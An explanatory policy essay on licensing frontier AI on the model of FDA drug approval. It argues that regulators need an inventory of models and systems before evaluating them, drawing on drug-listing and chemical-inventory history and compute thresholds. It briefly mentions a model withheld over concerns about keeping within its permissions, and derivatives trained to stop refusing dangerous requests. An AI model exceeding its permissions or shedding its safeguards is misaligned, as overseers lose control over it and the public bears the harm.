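# Licensing AI systems on the model of drug approval, and why regulators need an inventory first

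## What a licence is, and how a new drug gets one

A licence is official permission to do something that is illegal without it. A doctor needs one to practise medicine, and a drug company needs one, called marketing approval, to sell a new medicine. Over the past decade, some scientists, legislators and company heads have proposed requiring licences for the most powerful AI systems too. Their usual model is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States.

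On 6 October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who pioneered deep learning, told Nayeema Raza, host of the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*, that nobody can make a new drug and just put it on the market. The maker has to convince the FDA first, which takes a great deal of work and something like a billion dollars, and Hinton thinks AI companies should face at least that much. The fullest report of the remark is *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家. According to that report, Hinton sees a need for haste because AI already helps to improve AI, and he guessed that a year or two remain before things get much worse.

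The idea came up at a closed briefing for US senators that Hinton had recently attended, according to another Chinese site, 虎嗅网, in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He does not want to stop AI, and he compares regulation to a steering wheel rather than to brakes. Under his scheme, a company would have to show a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it. At present it can release the model and deal with the harm as it appears. According to IT之家, OpenAI tested its newest model, worried about how well it followed users' instructions and kept within its permissions, and held it back. On that account the company made the decision itself, whereas a licence would give that decision to a regulator.

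### What the licence would be for

An AI "product" can be either a model or an AI system, and the difference matters when a law depends on the word. A model is a trained set of numerical weights that turns inputs into outputs, and it can be stored on a disk as a file. According to 虎嗅网, Hinton also said on the podcast that a static file does nothing, and that the danger begins when a company runs the model, even if only to test it. An AI system is a model together with the software, tools, instructions and safeguards through which people use it. The same model carries different risks in a help-desk chatbot that only answers questions than in an agent that writes and runs code on a company's servers.

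The developer trains or alters a model, and the deployer puts a system into use. OpenAI is both. A hospital that builds a triage assistant on somebody else's model is only a deployer, though it may add its own safeguards and monitoring. Because deployers can make such additions, Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell suggest in *An FDA for AI* (2024) that a regulator might want to approve what deployers do as well. They add that this would be difficult because deployers usually know far less about a model than its developer does.

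Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall the copies, and anyone who trains a copy further also becomes a developer. Most licensing proposals target frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, whether or not their weights are open.

### Four instruments

Suppose a company finds in testing that its new model gives usable help with making a dangerous pathogen. What happens next depends on which kind of rule is in force, and people tend to confuse four kinds in public debate.

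If the law requires only registration, the company must tell an authority that the model exists and who is responsible for it. The company can then release the model without permission, and the authority knows whom to contact afterwards. Mandatory testing with disclosure goes further, because the company must run tests and hand over the results. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, took this approach by requiring developers of certain large models to report certain test results to the government. Officials would have learned of the pathogen finding, but the reporting requirement would not have let them block the model's release.

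Conformity assessment keeps some products off the market. The maker or an outside body checks the product against a standard before it is sold or used, and the European Union's AI Act requires such a check for AI in high-risk uses. But the check covers only requirements already written into the standard, so if the standard doesn't mention pathogens, a model could pass without being checked for risks involving them. Under a licensing system, the company may not go ahead until an authority agrees, and the authority can refuse.

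Some licences require no evidence about the product, as when a city caps its number of taxis and licenses them without studying each cab. The FDA uses a more specific kind of licensing, which Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation. It requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. Drug law combines the four instruments. A firm tells the FDA about a molecule before trying it on people, runs tests and reports them, meets manufacturing standards, and then waits for a decision.

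### One drug's way through the FDA

A new drug starts as one of tens of thousands of candidates, according to the FDA's *Drug Approval*, a case study of the process. Laboratory and animal studies eliminate most of them.

Before anyone takes the drug, the firm files an Investigational New Drug application with the regulator. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, the application must contain animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, plans for the proposed trials and the results of any earlier research in people. The firm also commits to obtaining volunteers' informed consent and a review by an ethics board. It must then wait 30 days before starting the trial, according to the FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*. During that time, a team that includes a medical officer, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist reviews the application. The team can impose a clinical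 hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, if the investigators are unqualified, if the material for volunteers is misleading, or if the application gives too little information about the risks. Holds are rare. More often, the reviewers send comments meant to improve the trial, and the agency gives firms wide latitude in designing it.

The FDA's veto also covers development, so a drug company can break the law by testing a drug on people too early as well as by selling it too early. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility that an AI regulator could similarly want to approve a large training run as well as the release that follows it.

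Trials run in phases of growing size. The table gives the FDA's own typical figures.

| Stage | Participants | Typical length | Share moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | None | 3–6 years | Not given |
| Phase 1 | 20–100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 25–30% |
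| FDA review | None | 6–12 months | Not given |
| Phase 4, after approval | Several thousand patients | Not given | Does not apply |

In Phase 1, researchers find out how much of the drug people can tolerate and what its immediate effects are. Phase 2 brings in patients with the disease. These trials are too small to show whether the drug helps, but they add safety data and help researchers design the next round. Phase 3 has to demonstrate a benefit. It also yields most of the safety data, because larger trials are more likely to reveal rare side effects. A side effect that affects one patient in a thousand has about an 18 per cent chance of appearing among 200 people who take the drug, and about a 95 per cent chance among 3,000. If it affects one in ten thousand, the chance among 3,000 people is only 26 per cent, so researchers still have to look for rare side effects after the drug is on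 sale.

The FDA does not make clear whether each of its success rates is a share of the drugs that entered that phase or of all the drugs that entered Phase 1. If it is a share of all the drugs that entered Phase 1, more than a quarter of the drugs that reach human trials get through Phase 3. If it is a share of those that entered each phase, far fewer do. CenterWatch, a trade publication on clinical research, counts trials instead of drugs. It reports that 59 per cent did not advance from Phase 1 to Phase 2, 35 per cent of those entering Phase 2 did not move to Phase 3, and 38 per cent of Phase 3 trials failed. The losses fall at different phases in the two sets of figures, but both show that firms spend years on many drugs that then fail, some because they are unsafe and others because they do too little good.

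Hinton's billion dollars is also a rough number. Ken Getz of the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development told CenterWatch that most drugs spend five to seven years in clinical phases, and that taking a typical drug through all of them costs several hundred million dollars directly. His cost figure, which like Hinton's comes without a calculation, leaves out the years of laboratory work and the money spent on drugs that failed, so the two figures can both be right.

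A firm that still believes in its drug after Phase 3 submits a New Drug Application, a huge dossier meant to show that the drug is, in the words of the FDA's *Step 4*, "safe and effective for its intended use in the population studied." Approval therefore covers a drug for a particular use. Traditionally the firm has needed data from two large controlled trials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, reviewers examine the drug's safety and effectiveness in the proposed use, the wording of the label, and whether the manufacturing methods assure the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. Inspectors also visit the plant. Reviewers then, according to the FDA, either approve the application or issue a "complete response letter", which withholds approval of the application as it stands.

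For a drug with a new active molecule, the agency first takes 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to file. It then aims to decide on approval within ten months, or six for a priority drug, according to ProPharma's *What to Expect During the NDA Review Process*, a guide by a consultancy for drug firms. The target for an ordinary drug is therefore about a year in total. Pharmacy Times (2025) puts the average at between 21 and 29 months before 1992, when Congress let the agency collect fees from applicants to pay for reviews. How fast a regulator decides evidently depends in part on how many reviewers it can pay for.

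The FDA continues to monitor a drug after approving it. The agency can require further studies, usually called Phase IV, and it collects reports of "adverse events", meaning harm that patients suffer while taking the drug. It also inspects factories and checks advertising. If new evidence changes its view of the drug, it can ask for a new warning on the label or take the drug off the market.

### Why the tests and the veto need each other

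Drug approval combines required tests with a veto, though a government could use either without the other. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the system works mostly because the two are combined. Reviewers who must base their decision on a trial have a reason to check how the firm ran it, and a firm that needs their approval has a reason to run it the way they want. The regulator's power to set rules for testing therefore depends on its power to refuse approval. A drug's label is an everyday example. Its wording incorporates what the firm learned in required experiments, and reviewers examine that wording before anyone can buy the drug.

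The arrangement also changes how much a firm tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company left alone would stop testing and launch a drug once it was 70 per cent sure that the drug was safe and useful, because a launch brings in money and other people bear part of the consequences of a mistake. If the regulator will not approve the drug below 95 per cent, the company must keep testing until it reaches that level or gives up. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the expense of approval regulation comes from this testing and little from the decision itself. The FDA's timings fit this, with six or seven years of trials before a review of a year at most. Some of that testing would happen anyway, since a firm wants to know whether its drug works before it spends money selling it, so the totals don't show how much the regulator adds.

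This extra testing also produces knowledge. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research organisation that studies the AI industry, cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to its project, who observed that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a motive to find out. The institute thinks similar regulation might make notoriously opaque AI systems easier to understand. This is a hope, but a reasonable one, because developers already study their models but can sell them without understanding them.

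Apart from avoiding fines, a drug firm has a motive to behave well because it will need approval for its future products. It has some medicines on sale and others in development, and the newest ones earn the most, partly because of patents. Even a rich firm therefore depends on future approvals, and it applies to the same agency each time. A good reputation with the FDA raises the chance of approval and shortens the expected wait. Carpenter and Ezell regard this as one of the strongest incentives in the system.

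Studies that firms promise to do after approval offer some evidence of what happens when the incentive to finish them weakens. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count by Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg of the commitments attached to drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, firms had fulfilled 26 of 85, or 31 per cent, and had submitted another 8 for review. A few of the others may have needed more than five years. Even so, the record looks poor beside that of the trials before approval, which a firm must complete to sell the drug at all. The FDA can still withdraw a drug over an unfinished study, but firms know that this is a drastic step once patients are taking it.

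Like a drug firm, a large AI company brings out one product after another and makes its money on the recent ones, so it would have a strong reason to comply with an agency that had to approve its next model. The incentive is much weaker for someone who downloads an open-weight model, alters it and posts the result once under a pseudonym. That person has no future application to protect and may never have filed one. The mechanism works only if the regulator can find the firm, the product and the tests, which is a lot to assume about AI.

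### How the United States came to approve drugs in advance

The FDA did not originally have the power to veto new drugs. Around 1900, almost anyone could sell almost anything as medicine. In the essay *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky, a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, gives the example of Clark Stanley, a cowboy who sold a "Snake Oil Liniment" and said that Hopi medicine men had taught him its virtues. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect medicines already on sale and remove them, but sellers still did not need permission to start selling. Vaccines were an exception, because a 1902 law had already set up something like approval before sale.

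The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required firms to submit a new drug to the agency before marketing it, but they had to make a case only for its safety. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 added the requirement to prove that the drug works. The full demand for evidence that Hinton has in mind came 56 years after the power to remove drugs from the market.

Crises drove some of this, but the law also depended on advances in science. Carpenter and Ezell stress how much the FDA's standards owed to developments outside the agency in pharmacology, statistics and the conduct of clinical trials. The idea of testing in phases owes much to cancer research at the National Cancer Institute. An agency in 1906 could not have required a modern Phase 3 trial, because nobody yet knew how to run one.

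Approval standards have kept changing. In some fields the FDA now approves most new drugs on "surrogate endpoints", which are measurements that stand in for what patients care about. For example, a trial can measure whether a cancer drug shrinks tumours sooner than it can measure whether the drug prolongs life. Researchers still disagree about the merits of this practice, because a surrogate is useful only to the extent that it predicts the real outcome. European regulators long asked for cheaper trials and less documentation than the FDA did. Europe then tightened its rules, rather than the United States loosening its own to compete, and many observers now consider European drug regulation the stricter of the two.

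This history gives Carpenter and Ezell hope that governments could use lighter rules on AI, such as registration and reporting, to learn what they would need to know before trying anything like a veto. But they acknowledge that drug regulators could learn from their failures over half a century because each failure, however terrible, was limited. If the worst forecasts about AI are right, there may be no recovering from the first serious failure. That risk is a reason to impose strict rules early, though the history of drug regulation suggests that nobody knows how to write them well at that stage.

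### How the idea reached AI

The idea behind Hinton's proposal is at least ten years old, although Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, presented it to readers of the business magazine *Entrepreneur* as new. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms" in 2016, and the AI Now Institute has found various groups calling for an "FDA for AI" since 2017, often alongside proposals for "nutritional labels" on AI systems. The idea reached Congress in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made AI a political subject. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, told senators to create "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI that evaluates large-scale deployment". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and Jason Matheny, the president of the research organisation RAND, argued for licences too. In September of that year, Senators Richard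 Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a law that included a licensing scheme. Libertarian writers opposed the idea almost immediately.

Sympathetic readers also had complaints. The AI Now Institute called the question of whether AI needs an FDA a "crude formulation" and preferred to ask how the FDA had transformed the market for medicines. Carpenter and Ezell found that the debate had relied mostly on vague metaphors. Some of the proposals they gathered would require a licence to develop a model, others to deploy one, and others to run a large data centre. What to license is rarely in question for drugs, because the law has settled on the molecule, and the rest of the procedure depends on it.

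## Why the inventory comes before the evaluation

Most proposals for licensing AI start with which dangers to test for and what result would be good enough. Another view is that a government has to start with an inventory, a list of the AI systems that exist or are in use within a stated scope. The law might require developers or deployers to enter their systems in a register, or officials might compile the inventory themselves from whatever information they can find.

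A law can require everyone who releases a powerful model to test it, but officials can't enforce that law until they know whom to contact and about which model. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register of frontier models and gives company registration as a simple precedent. A company that registers must name an agent to accept the legal papers that start a lawsuit or an enforcement action. The FDA has had the same difficulty with medicines that firms sell without approval. According to its *Marketed Unapproved Drugs* (2011), a staff guide it withdrew in 2020, there were perhaps several thousand such products on the US market. The agency had no complete data on them and had to identify each one before it could consider taking action.

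A regulator also has to know which systems its test results apply to. A 95 per cent pass rate is reassuring only if the tested systems resemble the ones people use. And because testers are scarce, somebody must decide which systems they test first, which is hard without knowing which systems exist.

### A pass rate with most of the systems missing

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 AI systems in use and its regulator has a list of 200 of them. The regulator tests all 200, finds that 190 pass, and announces a pass rate of 95 per cent. Suppose also that 20 per cent of the 800 unlisted systems would fail, perhaps because developers who neglect registration also tend to neglect safety. That would add 160 failures and bring the national pass rate down to 83 per cent. The regulator would have found only 10 of the 170 failing systems.

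The regulator cannot correct this from its own results, because it cannot tell from 200 tests on listed systems how the unlisted ones would perform. The true pass rate would be 99 per cent if all the unlisted systems passed and 19 per cent if they all failed. Even if they passed at the same rate as the listed ones, making the 95 per cent figure correct, 40 of the country's 50 failing systems would be untested.

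A full list would help even if the regulator could still run only 200 tests. It could pick 200 systems at random from the 1,000, and its estimate of the pass rate would usually come within five percentage points of the true 83 per cent. It would also find about 34 failures instead of 10. If the list recorded what each system does and how many people use it, the regulator could instead use its 200 tests on the systems that could do the most harm.

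The example treats every system as equally important, which may make the gap look worse than it is. In *FDA's Approval Status of Drugs Paid for by Medicaid*, the HHS Office of Inspector General compared the drugs that a US public health insurance programme paid for in 2008 with the FDA's directory. Only 62 per cent of the drugs had an approved application number there, but they accounted for 75 per cent of the spending. The rest had no such number or were not listed at all. Use of AI is probably more concentrated, since a few chatbots have a very large share of the users. A regulator that listed the 200 biggest systems might therefore know about most of what people use. But it would need some estimate of what was missing from the list to be sure of that, and a little-used system can still be dangerous.

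### What a drug regulator can take for granted

Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that have let approval regulation work for medicines: the product and the firms are identifiable, the number of firms is manageable, the regulator can observe testing and development, and tests exist that can measure the risks. An inventory cannot provide those tests, and it helps with some of the other conditions much more than with the rest.

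Nobody can compile an inventory of AI systems without first deciding what counts as a single system. Drug law made that decision with categories such as the "Investigational New Drug", but it is unclear when an altered AI model should count as a new one. A good answer would also help regulators interpret evidence of harm. Drug reviewers can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they know the patients all took the same substance. When one AI system causes harm, a regulator can draw conclusions about another only if it knows how alike the two are.

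An inventory helps most with identifying firms. Drug companies tend to make themselves known, partly because they must claim a patent on a molecule to protect it. The FDA deals with the "sponsor", the firm that files the application, even if another laboratory discovered the molecule. An AI register could likewise list who is responsible for each entry. Carpenter and Ezell think that the originators of the main AI models are well known "for the moment", but that outsiders know far less about the AI industry as a whole than about banks or drug companies. This is partly because nobody regulates the industry. A regulated firm usually has to set up a compliance department, whose records make it easier to learn about the firm.

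Observing the testing is harder. Clinical trials take place in hospitals and research clinics and often involve outside statisticians and funding bodies, so many people know when one is under way. A developer can test an AI model with a few employees and some computers. An inventory entry gives an inspector somebody to ask, but little else. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with banking, where regulators see hundreds of figures about each bank every quarter and US government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

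A new medicine is also difficult to develop and sell in secret. Patients want their insurers to pay, and insurers want to see the drug on a list of treatments they cover, so a seller who avoids the FDA loses much of the market. An AI register that relies on firms to report themselves, by contrast, needs an outside check to catch those that don't. McKernon and colleagues would create one by requiring businesses that use a frontier model to verify that its developer has registered it. Carpenter and Ezell mention that companies supplying computing power could also provide a check by noticing very large training runs. In an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Carpenter suggested that AI laboratories might end up monitoring one another.

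Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation partly depends on an industry having only a few large producers, though they admit there is no proof. An inventory would show how many AI developers there are. A licensing agency might cope with 15 developers who each need close attention. If there were 15,000, the government would need a different plan, and it would be better to learn that before passing the law.

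### Products already in use

A regulator can keep a new product off the market until it is approved. Drug firms must apply to the FDA, and their applications give the agency a list of new drugs. An AI regulator that dealt only with new models could build its inventory in much the same way.

Companies whose products are already in use have no reason to apply for approval, so officials have to find those products themselves. Taking them off the market can also hurt the people who rely on them. In 1997 the FDA declared that every levothyroxine tablet, a treatment for an underactive thyroid, needed an approved application. But it let manufacturers keep selling unapproved tablets for three years, later extended to four, because patients needed the drug and had no adequate substitute.

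In 1962 Congress told the FDA to review the effectiveness of the drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. The FDA could identify these drugs because each had an application on file. It hired the National Academy of Sciences, which set up 30 panels of six professionals to judge more than 3,400 products. The agency told a House committee that these products had more than 16,000 claimed uses (Karst, 2016, *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*). By 1984 it had found about 2,225 of the products, or 65 per cent, effective for at least one use.

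Before 1962 the FDA had let firms sell identical or similar copies of an approved drug without applying separately, and it told the committee that there were about five copies for every approved product. On that estimate, the review affected some 17,000 copies. The agency applied its verdict on each original drug to all its copies. It could therefore decide that a drug didn't work without knowing everyone who sold it, but to get a particular copy off the market it had to know that the copy existed.

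The review is not quite finished. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* gives May 2026 as the date of the latest final decision, and a few proceedings remain open. The drugs involved are still on sale because the agency's policy is to leave a product on the market until the proceedings end. Gaps in the list of drugs cannot explain most of the delay. Manufacturers asked for hearings when the agency ruled against them, and a government that required licences for AI systems already in use could expect well-advised companies to do the same.

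Expert panels were already sending in reports in the late 1960s, before the FDA had a proper list of the drugs on sale. Manufacturers had to register every year, so the FDA knew who they were, but not what each one made. In the Drug Listing Act, *Public Law 92-387* (1972), the U.S. Congress declared that the government had "no ready means" of finding out except by inspecting factories from time to time. The Act required every registered firm to file a list of its drugs with copies of their labels and, for drugs that needed approval, a reference to its authority for selling them. Firms also had to report changes each June and December, including any drug they had stopped making. Congress wanted to know about discontinued drugs partly because officials were spending time on enforcement against drugs already off the market.

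The FDA needed a less complete list for medicines sold without a prescription. It had planned to review these one at a time as well, but decided that would take too many resources. From 1972 it reviewed them by class instead, with a panel for antacids, another for cold remedies and so on, and then published the ingredients, claims and labelling it would allow in each class. A product that follows these rules needs no application. The agency could write a rule for antacids without knowing the name of every antacid, though it still had to find the ones that broke the rule.

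A register lets a regulator find out which products are being sold without approval. In 1983 an injectable vitamin E product called E-Ferol, sold without FDA approval, was linked to adverse reactions in about 100 premature infants, of whom 40 died. A congressman asked what else was on the market without an approved application. The trade paper Pink Sheet reported in *FDA's List of Drugs Marketed Without Approved NDAs* that the agency used its listing files from June 1984 to produce 1,524 pages naming 5,150 drugs. About 2,400 were of a kind first sold before 1938, such as codeine and digitalis, and another 1,800 were still under the 1962 review. More than 400 of the remainder had a different sort of licence. The FDA could hardly have answered the congressman's question before the Drug Listing Act of 1972, but it had the Act for more than a decade and compiled this list only after the infants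 had died.

Keeping a register accurate takes continuing work too. In *The Food and Drug Administration's National Drug Code Directory* (2006), the HHS Office of Inspector General compared the FDA's list with a commercial database available to pharmacies and insurers. The FDA's list had 123,856 entries in February 2005. The auditors estimated that 34,257 of these were for products that had left the market or should never have been listed, and that 9,187 prescription products on sale were missing. The FDA thought the method exaggerated the problem. Still, firms risked little by leaving a drug out, because as of August 2005 the agency had never taken action against a firm for that alone.

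In a more recent case, the FDA brought e-cigarettes under its tobacco rules in 2016, after they had been on sale in the United States for most of a decade. Nearly all of them now needed authorisation, but the agency let those already in shops stay there while their makers prepared applications, and it kept changing the deadline until a court set one for 2020. Makers then applied for authorisation of millions of products, because each combination of features such as flavour and nicotine strength counted separately. The FDA rejected the great majority and has authorised a few dozen, but shops still sell unauthorised disposable devices. The deadline produced a rough list, mostly of products whose makers wanted to sell them legally.

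### A long list and very few tests

The United States regulated industrial chemicals in the order that the argument recommends. After the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) became law in 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made an inventory before it began reviewing any chemicals. Companies submitted most of their information on chemicals in commerce since 1975 between January and May 1978, according to *What is the TSCA Chemical Substance Inventory?*. The agency published the first version in 1979, and the inventory soon listed about 62,000 substances.

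The EPA treats a chemical on this inventory as "existing" and any other as "new", and a company has to notify the agency at least 90 days before it starts making a new one. Manufacturers therefore had a good reason to get their chemicals onto the list while they could. An AI register could use the same incentive by offering easier treatment to systems that developers declare before a deadline. The drawback is that dangerous products also get the easier treatment.

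Very little testing followed. In *Chemical Regulation*, Stephenson (2006) testified to the Senate for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. He said the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals and had banned or restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. To order a test, the agency first had to show that existing data were inadequate, that testing was necessary, and that either the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or production and exposure were substantial. Officials therefore often needed evidence about a chemical before they could require testing. Making a rule to require it could take from two to ten years.

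The agency got further with new chemicals, which it reviewed before they reached the market. Companies didn't have to test these either, so the agency's scientists estimated how toxic each one might be by comparing it with similar molecules. Such estimates are a weak substitute for tests, but the reviews still led to some action to reduce the risks of more than 3,600 new chemicals. Putting conditions on a product was evidently much easier before anyone had built a business on it.

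The inventory did help the EPA choose among the chemicals already in use. In 1998 the agency identified roughly 2,800 that were made or imported in quantities of over a million pounds a year, and asked the manufacturers to volunteer basic safety data. They agreed for most of these chemicals, but more than 200 still had no volunteer when Stephenson testified. In Europe, by contrast, a company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year must submit safety and toxicity data when it registers, according to McKernon and colleagues. The same form puts the substance on the list and starts its evaluation, which suggests that the two steps can happen close together.

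The American list also went out of date, because companies had a reason to add chemicals and hardly any reason to remove them. In 2009 the GAO still wrote of "roughly 80,000 industrial chemicals in use". A 2016 law required the EPA to find out how many were actually in use. Manufacturers and processors sent in more than 90,000 responses, and EPA (2019) reported that only 40,655 of the 86,228 chemicals on the inventory, or 47 per cent, were active. A chemical counted as active if it had been in commerce at any point in the ten years up to June 2016.

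Anyone who had calculated the share of chemicals tested had therefore divided by about twice the right number. Correcting this barely changed the overall conclusion, since 200 chemicals out of 40,000 is still half of one per cent, but it helped the agency plan, because it could stop considering tens of thousands of substances that nobody was selling. The list has stayed about the same size since, with 42,578 active chemicals out of 86,862 in July 2025, according to the EPA's *How to Access the TSCA Inventory*.

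The 2016 law also made it easier for the EPA to order tests, but the agency still has to use that power. In December 2024 it named five chemicals as high priorities for evaluation. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that, by the middle of 2026, the EPA had issued no test orders since October 2024. An agency can use an inventory to decide where to start, but it also needs the legal power, money and will to continue.

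### Testing without a list

Governments already evaluate frontier models without an inventory. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the United States followed with what is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In late 2024 the two bodies tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. In 2025 CAISI tested open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Neither body needed a legally required list of the world's AI systems first, because anyone who follows the field could name the leading companies. It made sense to begin with the most capable models because they are also the most likely source of the worst dangers that people want licensing to prevent.

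If AI testers had waited for a complete inventory before running their first evaluation, they would now know less about how to test anything.

Some evaluations don't need an inventory. The result of testing one model doesn't depend on how many other models exist. The FDA's panels were also judging drugs before the Drug Listing Act existed.

The claim is much stronger for a regime that is supposed to cover a market. Suppose CAISI tested five models and all five were safe. That result would not show that the AI systems in American hospitals were safe, or that no developer had released a dangerous model without telling anyone. A regulator could also know the leading companies without knowing all their models. Carpenter and Ezell describe a regulator that sees a laboratory but not all of its tests, one that approves the original model but never sees a modified version, and one that doesn't know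 the laboratory exists. Better tests would not help in the last case.

A licensing law has to deal with all three, because people would reasonably take it to mean that every system around them either has a licence or doesn't need one. The government can start testing before it finishes an inventory, but it needs a reasonably good one before it can say that this is true.

How much work the inventory takes depends on the law's scope. If the law covers only new models from frontier developers, the first list might fit on a page, and new applications would keep it up to date. McKernon and colleagues propose a similar register, though without a licence attached. Writing in September 2024, they would set the threshold above the models already deployed but low enough to catch the next generation. Old AI models tend to fall out of use faster than old drugs, so a rule that applies only to new models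 will cover more of the market each year.

Copies of an open-weight model can stay in use indefinitely. A law that covered those copies would give its regulator the task the FDA faced in 1962, which was to evaluate products already in use. The regulator would have to do this without application files like the 3,400 that the FDA started with.

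## Deciding what has to be listed

Before a government can require people to register their AI, it has to decide what each entry represents, and then which models or systems matter enough to need one.

### One entry or five thousand

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company releases an open-weight model in three sizes. Over the next year, other people publish 200 derivatives made by further training, merging or compression. By then, 5,000 organisations are each running one of the 203 models in their products and offices. The register needs 1 entry if the law counts the original release as a whole, 3 if it counts each size, 203 if it also counts derivatives, and 5,000 if it counts each organisation's use.

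A single entry could cover a whole family of models, and officials would then know who released it and whom to contact. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, was originally eight models, the largest roughly a thousand times the size of the smallest, and by 2024 at least fifty models could go under that name. McKernon and colleagues prefer listing families because it saves paperwork. They would let the most capable version represent the rest, and they compare this with the FDA letting a firm register several strengths of one medicine together. But doctors can usually predict what a double dose will do, whereas a model ten times larger may be able to do things that the small one can't. The small one may also have weaker safeguards, which a test of the large one wouldn't reveal.

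With three entries, the regulator has one for each set of weights the company released. Testers always run a particular set of weights, so a test result belongs to that set. The 200 derivatives are still missing, including any whose makers trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

A register of all 203 would include those. If testers found a flaw in the original, officials could look up which derivatives might have inherited it, much as the FDA applied its verdict on an original drug to the copies. But most of the 200 makers would be students, hobbyists and small firms with nothing dangerous to report, and anyone who had removed the safeguards on purpose would be the least likely to file. The regulator also wouldn't know whether a given model was running in a hospital or not being used at all.

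The count of 5,000 is a count of deployments. With a list of these, officials could warn every hospital that used a faulty model, and could give hospitals priority over restaurants that only use it to write menus. But they would have 5,000 filings about one model family, mostly from organisations that know little about how the model was trained or tested. Unless each filing named the underlying model, nobody could tell that a single flaw might affect all 5,000 deployments.

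The number of AI systems can differ widely from the number of models or deployments. If a software firm builds one triage assistant and sells it to 400 hospitals, that is one system with 400 deployments. If a bank builds six assistants on the same model, it has six systems. A register of systems would record the tools and safeguards that a list of model weights leaves out.

The European Union defines a model broadly. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model starts with the large training run that gives it its general abilities, and whatever its developer does to it afterwards is part of the same model. The invented company therefore has three models if it trained its three sizes separately, but a literal reading gives only one if it made the two smaller ones by compressing the largest. The Commission admits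 that such techniques make it hard to say where a model ends.

A regulator deciding on releases needs an entry for each set of weights, while one dealing with products already in use needs to know which systems exist and where people run them. A regulator could probably get most of the benefit of listing every system and location by registering the released weights and requiring only deployers in sensitive places, such as hospitals and power grids, to say which entry they use.

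### Where to draw the line

A law has to define its "covered models", the ones it applies to, because nobody proposes to list every model. Legislators have tried several criteria, and Europe's AI Act uses three of them. California's frontier law combines computing power with revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies its figures. The AI company Anthropic (2026) has proposed a variant for federal law. *Executive Order 14409*, which President Trump signed in June, relies on a test of what a model can do (Federal Register, 2026).

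| Criterion | Rule | Where the line falls | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act, models presumed to pose "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| Training compute | California and New York, "frontier models" | More than 10^26 operations | California in force, New York from January 2027 |
| Measured capability | Executive Order 14409, "covered frontier models" | A level on a classified test of cyber skills | Voluntary scheme |
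| Intended use | EU AI Act, "high-risk" systems | Uses such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure | Applies from December 2027 |
| Number of users | EU AI Act, one ground for designating a model | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | In force |
| Revenue | California and New York, "large" developers | More than $500 million in the previous year | As above |
| Revenue or spending | Anthropic's framework, on top of 10^25 FLOP | More than $500 million a year from AI, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Proposed |

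Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training data. For a model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion fragments, this gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion fragments would bring the estimate to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

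This measure is useful because a developer can calculate it before training starts, since it has to book the computers. This lets the EU require a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the line, even if training has not finished. The developer can argue that its model is an exception because it falls short of the most advanced ones, but the Commission won't accept planned safeguards as a reason. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line.

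A much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, indicates which models count as general-purpose, provided they can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech is outside the rules, however much compute went into it. Compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do, but the Commission uses it because it has found no other measure as easy to check.

Outsiders find it harder to check a model's training compute. When the research group Epoch AI compiled a list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, several developers had disclosed too little for a direct estimate. Epoch looked for candidates that scored as well on benchmarks as models known to exceed that threshold.

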